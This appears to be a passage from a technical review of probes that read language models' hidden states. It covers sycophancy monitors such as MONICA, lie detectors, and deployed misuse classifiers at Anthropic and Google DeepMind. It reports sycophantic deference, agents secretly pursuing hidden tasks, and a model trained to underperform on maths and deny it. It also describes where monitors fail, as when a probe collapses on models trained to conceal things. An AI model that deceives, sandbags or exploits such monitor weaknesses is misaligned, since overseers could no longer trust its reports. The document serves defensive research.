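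The direction worked less well on false presuppositions. Lavi and colleagues tested it on SelfAware and CREPE, using labelled examples from each dataset to set a new cutoff. F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, where the old cutoff gave 36% to 46%. Weak transfer isn't surprising, because a passage that lacks an answer has little in common with a question that assumes something false.

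Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, argue for keeping these cases separate. They studied questions that are impossible under a formal rule, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Across 11 models, a single direction separated impossible from possible questions with an average AUROC of 0.94, even though models sometimes answered the impossible ones with a number. In Mistral-7B, steering along the direction changed whether the model treated a problem as invalid more often than steering in a random direction did, by 33 to 44 percentage points. On a collection of false-premise questions, similar directions reached AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.90, but Du and Hu didn't try steering on those questions.

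Even for mathematics, the evidence that models use such signals is mixed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers steered a model along a direction for whether it believed a problem was solvable, without changing its final answers. None of these studies shows that the signal causes a model to object to false premises in ordinary questions.

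The practical results are also discouraging. Kamiński and colleagues built gates that replaced a model's answer with a refusal whenever a probe flagged the question as unanswerable. To test whether the probes would generalise, they trained each one on different kinds of questions from those it was tested on. In four models, the gates raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over plain answering, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did 5 to 9 points better than the gates.

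The main fault was again the cutoff. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the gate flagged 94–99% of the mathematics questions and none of the questions from one reading test, although it usually ranked the questions within each collection better than chance. They advise against using such gates as a safeguard. However, their questions lacked information or had no known answer, and did not centre on false premises. On CREPE, a one-line instruction made Llama dispute 57% of the sound questions, so a probe may be more useful there.

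## Running a probe while the model writes

Wagner's probe read each question once, before the model began its answer. But a model can also give in partway through its reasoning, so a monitor may have to keep reading as the model writes. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor for sycophancy. When the reasoning drifts towards a suggested answer, the system steers the model away from agreement for the rest of the text. They tested it on three reasoning models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

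### How the loop works

To collect examples of a model deferring to a wrong answer, the researchers had the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions that each came with one. The user suggested the wrong answer in some questions, and in others it appeared in leaked metadata, a fake security alert or a piece of code for checking answers. GPT-4o then picked out sentences in which Qwen3 deferred to the suggestion, such as "The user says C, so I will go with C", and sentences in which it did not. From these, the researchers built 2,000 examples of each kind and trained a probe at every layer. They also computed a steering vector v, the difference-of-means direction from the non-sycophantic examples to the sycophantic ones.

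While the model writes, the system repeats these steps:

1. It waits until the model has ended three more sentences.
2. At each of three layers (30 to 32 of 36 in the 4B model), it averages the hidden states of the last five tokens.
3. The probe for each layer turns that average into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the highest score is above 0.5, the system sets a new steering strength α from the average of the three scores, s̄.
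5. It adds α·v to the hidden states in a band of layers (25 to 33 in the same model) for the tokens that follow.

The strength in the fourth step is

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) · s̄

Because v points towards sycophancy, α has to be negative to suppress it. Suppose α_min is −1 and α_max is −5. If the three layers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest is above 0.5 and the average is 0.6, so α becomes −1 − 4 × 0.6 = −3.4. Steering starts at α_min, so unless that is zero, the system steers the model a little before any score first exceeds 0.5. The paper doesn't give the actual steering strengths.

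A monitor that checks only every few sentences can react late. In Duszenko's tsunami conversation, the model turned to the user's wrong answer in its fifth sentence. A monitor that checks after the third and sixth sentences would start steering only after the model had written its excuse, which would stay in the text and influence what came next. Duszenko suggests regenerating that sentence instead. He also found that such sentences cluster in the first 5–15% of the reasoning, so the earliest checks matter most.

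Each check takes little computation because it uses only three probe readings and the model writes no extra text. Majority voting, one of the alternatives in the paper, requires five complete answers. But Hu and colleagues don't report how much delay the loop adds or how often it raises a false alarm.

### More right answers, but not less agreement

The tests used competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and moral scenarios from MMLU, each with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. These are the results when the user suggested the answer, averaged over the three models. "Right" is the share of correct answers and "planted" the share that matched the suggestion:

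| Method | AIME: right | AIME: planted | GPQA: right | GPQA: planted | MMLU: right | MMLU: planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.3% | 4.6% | 31.6% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 37.9% |
| Prompt to criticise its own draft | 36.8% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 29.4% | 9.4% | 30.4% | 39.0% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Steering with a general sycophancy vector | 32.8% | 8.3% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 39.7% | 36.8% |
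| MONICA | 43.8% | 13.7% | 35.5% | 41.4% | 42.7% | 34.2% |

MONICA gave the most correct answers on all three, though it barely beat majority voting on MMLU. On AIME, it also chose the planted answer most often. It had the highest share of correct answers in nine of the 12 combinations of benchmark and cue, but the lowest share of planted answers in only two.

The shares of right and planted answers can rise together because many answers were neither. With majority voting, 62% of the AIME answers were neither, compared with 42.5% with MONICA. These include other wrong options and replies in which the scoring software found no answer. Some of MONICA's gain may therefore come from models finishing with a readable answer more often, rather than from resisting the user.

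The gains over no intervention were modest. On the moral scenarios, the eight-billion-parameter model's share of right answers rose from 38.1% to 43.6% when the user made the suggestion, and by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points with the other cues. The full system also beat the same steering without the monitor for every kind of cue, which suggests that adjusting the steering strength during the reasoning helps. But the tests did not include steering in random directions, which corrected many wrong answers in the experiments on written checks.

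A more serious gap in MONICA's tests is that the planted answer was always wrong. When an alarm indicates that the model is deferring, MONICA steers it away from deference whether or not the user is right. Shapira and colleagues found that removing weights behind sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections. MONICA's tests can't show whether it has the same side effect.

### Sentences that give themselves away

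Hu and colleagues built MONICA's probes from examples that contain open statements of deference, because the hidden states of whole sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses were hard to tell apart. In their printed example of the monitor at work, Qwen3-4B repeatedly writes that it will go along with a professor's answer. A program that read only the text might have flagged the same passages, but the paper doesn't compare the monitor with such a program.

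Duszenko did make that comparison. His probes clearly beat the words alone in only one model, a Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That is also the largest model tested in MONICA, so the monitor may well be detecting more than the wording there. It is less clear what the monitor detects in the two Qwen3 models.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate sycophancy more carefully. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states at layer 19 into 65,536 features, and kept those whose average activation rose with each increase in sycophancy. For example, they would drop a feature with average activations of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 from the neutral reply to the most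 sycophantic one, because it falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

A classifier using only the cascading features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. An ordinary probe using all the features was as accurate on the original data, but its accuracy fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% in three new settings, such as office scenarios, while the classifier's stayed at 98.3% or above. Using only the cascading features therefore seems to make detection more robust to a change of subject.

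The task was easy, though. The classifier saw finished replies from the two extremes and the middle, all written on instruction. The levels were also less evenly spaced than the method assumes. A language model that scored the replies from −10 to 10 gave the "neutral" ones an average of 6.0 and the three sycophantic levels 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, reached only 60–64%, since it could be marked wrong for calling a "neutral" reply sycophantic.

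To steer the model, the researchers set the selected features to zero throughout the reply, with no threshold or alarm. This took about 1.1 times the computing resources of running the model normally. On 50 prompts, it lowered a sycophancy score to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a general sycophancy vector. Instructing the model not to be sycophantic also gave a score of 0.33. The score measures whether a reply validates the user, avoids directness and accepts the user's framing. The prompts mostly ask for opinions, so a low score doesn't show that the model has rejected anything false.

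### Detectors of knowing falsehoods

Researchers have tested probes for lying on far larger models than probes for sycophancy. The share of deceptive responses these probes catch depends heavily on the threshold. A probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the code corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

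Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The detectors worked better on more capable models. But when the researchers trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as a fixed belief about the user's gender, the 2025 probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but a cutoff set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place for these models.

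Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more varied training data and larger probes. They trained the probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. The models ranged from 2 to 550 billion parameters and also included the large open model Kimi K3. When AI agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

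One of their tests examines something close to uncritical acceptance. They chose exam questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts, then added an answer key that pointed to a different option. They kept cases where the model switched without mentioning the key in its visible answer, and removed its reasoning. For comparison, they used cases where the key agreed with the model. They then added the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The detector's score was the difference between the probe's readings of the two replies.

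In Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, the most complex probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, so a probe can work even when the text doesn't openly reveal the deference. But the switched answers were probably wrong more often than the others, so the probe may have relied partly on an ordinary signal for truth. The model's output margin between "Yes" and "No" also separated the groups almost perfectly at these sizes, so the probe added little to it, as in the larger models on logic problems.

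### Why such a detector may stay silent

Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss many accepted premises:

| What happens with the false premise | Uncritical acceptance? | Knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact and repeats the error | No | No |
| The model has the fact, fails to retrieve it and repeats the error | Yes | No |
| The model registers the conflict and repeats the error anyway | Yes | Yes |
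| The model registers the conflict but never states the premise | Yes | No |

If Yuan and colleagues are right that a false year disturbs retrieval, the Einstein question belongs in the second row. In that case, the model doesn't represent 1920 as wrong, so a lie detector should not fire.

The fourth row matters because people often accept a premise without repeating it. Suppose a user asks what Einstein did to earn the 1920 prize, and the model replies that he explained the photoelectric effect. The reply is true but leaves the wrong year uncorrected. A follow-up such as "Was everything in the question correct?" would make the acceptance explicit, so a probe could score it. But it would also ask the model to judge the question, so the result would no longer show whether the model had checked the premise unprompted. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try such follow-ups with false-presupposition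 questions.

Their weakest result came from a trained model that underperforms on mathematics questions in English and denies doing so. The probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until something in the context brings it up. A simpler possibility is that the probe was detecting a contradiction in the text. The example is evidence against the denial, and most of the probe's training consisted of statements that contradicted earlier text.

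### Probes in deployed systems

In 2026, two developers published details of probes built for their commercial models. Both developers use the probes to detect misuse rather than false premises, but the engineering problems are similar.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states throughout every exchange. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second language model scores the exchange too, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The researchers ran the system alongside live traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of those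 refusals would presumably have been justified.

The whole system uses about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier one that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange, though part of the reduction comes from newer models and other optimisations. It uses an eighth of the compute of a two-stage system that had a small language model in place of the probe. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

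A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic's system therefore smooths the scores with a running average:

m_t = β·z_t + (1 − β)·m_{t−1}

Here z_t is the probe's score for the current token and m_t is the smoothed score. Suppose β is 0.2, the threshold is 2 and m starts at zero. A single token scoring 6 raises m to only 1.2, which doesn't trigger the alarm. A run of tokens scoring 3 raises m to 0.6, 1.08, 1.46, 1.77 and then 2.02, which triggers the alarm at the fifth token. Smoothing dampens isolated spikes but delays the alarm slightly.

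Long inputs cause a different problem. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. How a probe combined its scores made an enormous difference:

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
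|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a whole prompt dilutes a short signal. If ten tokens score 8 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.91, and the prompt looks harmless. Using only the single highest score causes false alarms, because a long text nearly always contains something that scores high. The ten-token window is a compromise between the two. A false premise may also occupy only one clause of a long conversation, so a monitor for premises would probably need something similar.

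Google's system also passes uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. In the tests, this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash reading every prompt and cost roughly a fiftieth as much, though the uncertainty was large. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini.

### Choosing the reading point, the threshold and the response

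An operator who wants to catch accepted premises must first decide when to read the probe. Reading at the end of the question takes the least compute and lets the monitor act before the user sees anything. But the model hasn't accepted the premise yet, so the probe can only flag a suspicious question. Duszenko's probes for sycophancy were also less accurate there than at the sentence where the model gave in. Reading after the answer, with a follow-up question, gives the probe the most information, but the system then has to hold the answer back or correct it afterwards. In a long conversation, a truth probe may also have swapped true and false on the topic under discussion, whichever point the operator chooses.

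The choice of layers affects accuracy more than it affects the amount of computation. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer and got worse as the researchers removed layers. MONICA reads three layers. The cascading features come from a single layer, the only one with a suitable public autoencoder.

The right threshold depends on how often the monitor checks. MONICA makes 100 checks on a chain of thought with 300 sentences. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, if the checks were independent. Neighbouring checks are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the operator should still set the threshold using whole conversations. Those conversations should also resemble the ones being monitored, since Cooney and colleagues' probes failed with a cutoff set on ordinary chat. Hollinsworth and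 colleagues set their 1% thresholds for agents on the test data itself, and warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. By that standard, using Wagner's probe would be worse than never objecting. With the probe, Llama missed 58% of false premises and disputed 14% of sound questions, for a weighted error of (10 × 14 + 58) / 11 = 18. A model that never objected would miss all the false premises but dispute no sound questions, for a weighted error of 100 / 11 ≈ 9.

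A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers a second check that the user never sees, because it then just uses some extra computing time. Even a weak probe can save money by limiting that check to the questions it flags. Both deployed systems use their probes this way. The second check has to be accurate, however. When Wang and colleagues asked small models to check premises, the models often disputed sound questions too, so an operator would probably need a stronger model for this step.

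A search could supply the fact that the model failed to retrieve. It would also put "1921" into the text alongside the user's "1920", which might make the conflict easier for a probe to detect. Neither developer describes a system that does this, and searching isn't a safe default, because retrieved passages made Qwen2.5-7B object to nearly everything. Warning the user takes less computation and doesn't change the answer. But at the rates in Wagner's test, most warnings would appear on questions without a false premise, and users might learn to ignore them.

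Automatic steering is the hardest response to justify at present. It changes the answer without adding any evidence about who is right, and the tests covered here, of MONICA and the cascading features, used models with at most eight billion parameters. The deployed probes run on much more capable models, but they detect dangerous requests. An operator of a large model would therefore have to test a premise monitor from scratch, including on conversations where the user is right and the model is wrong.
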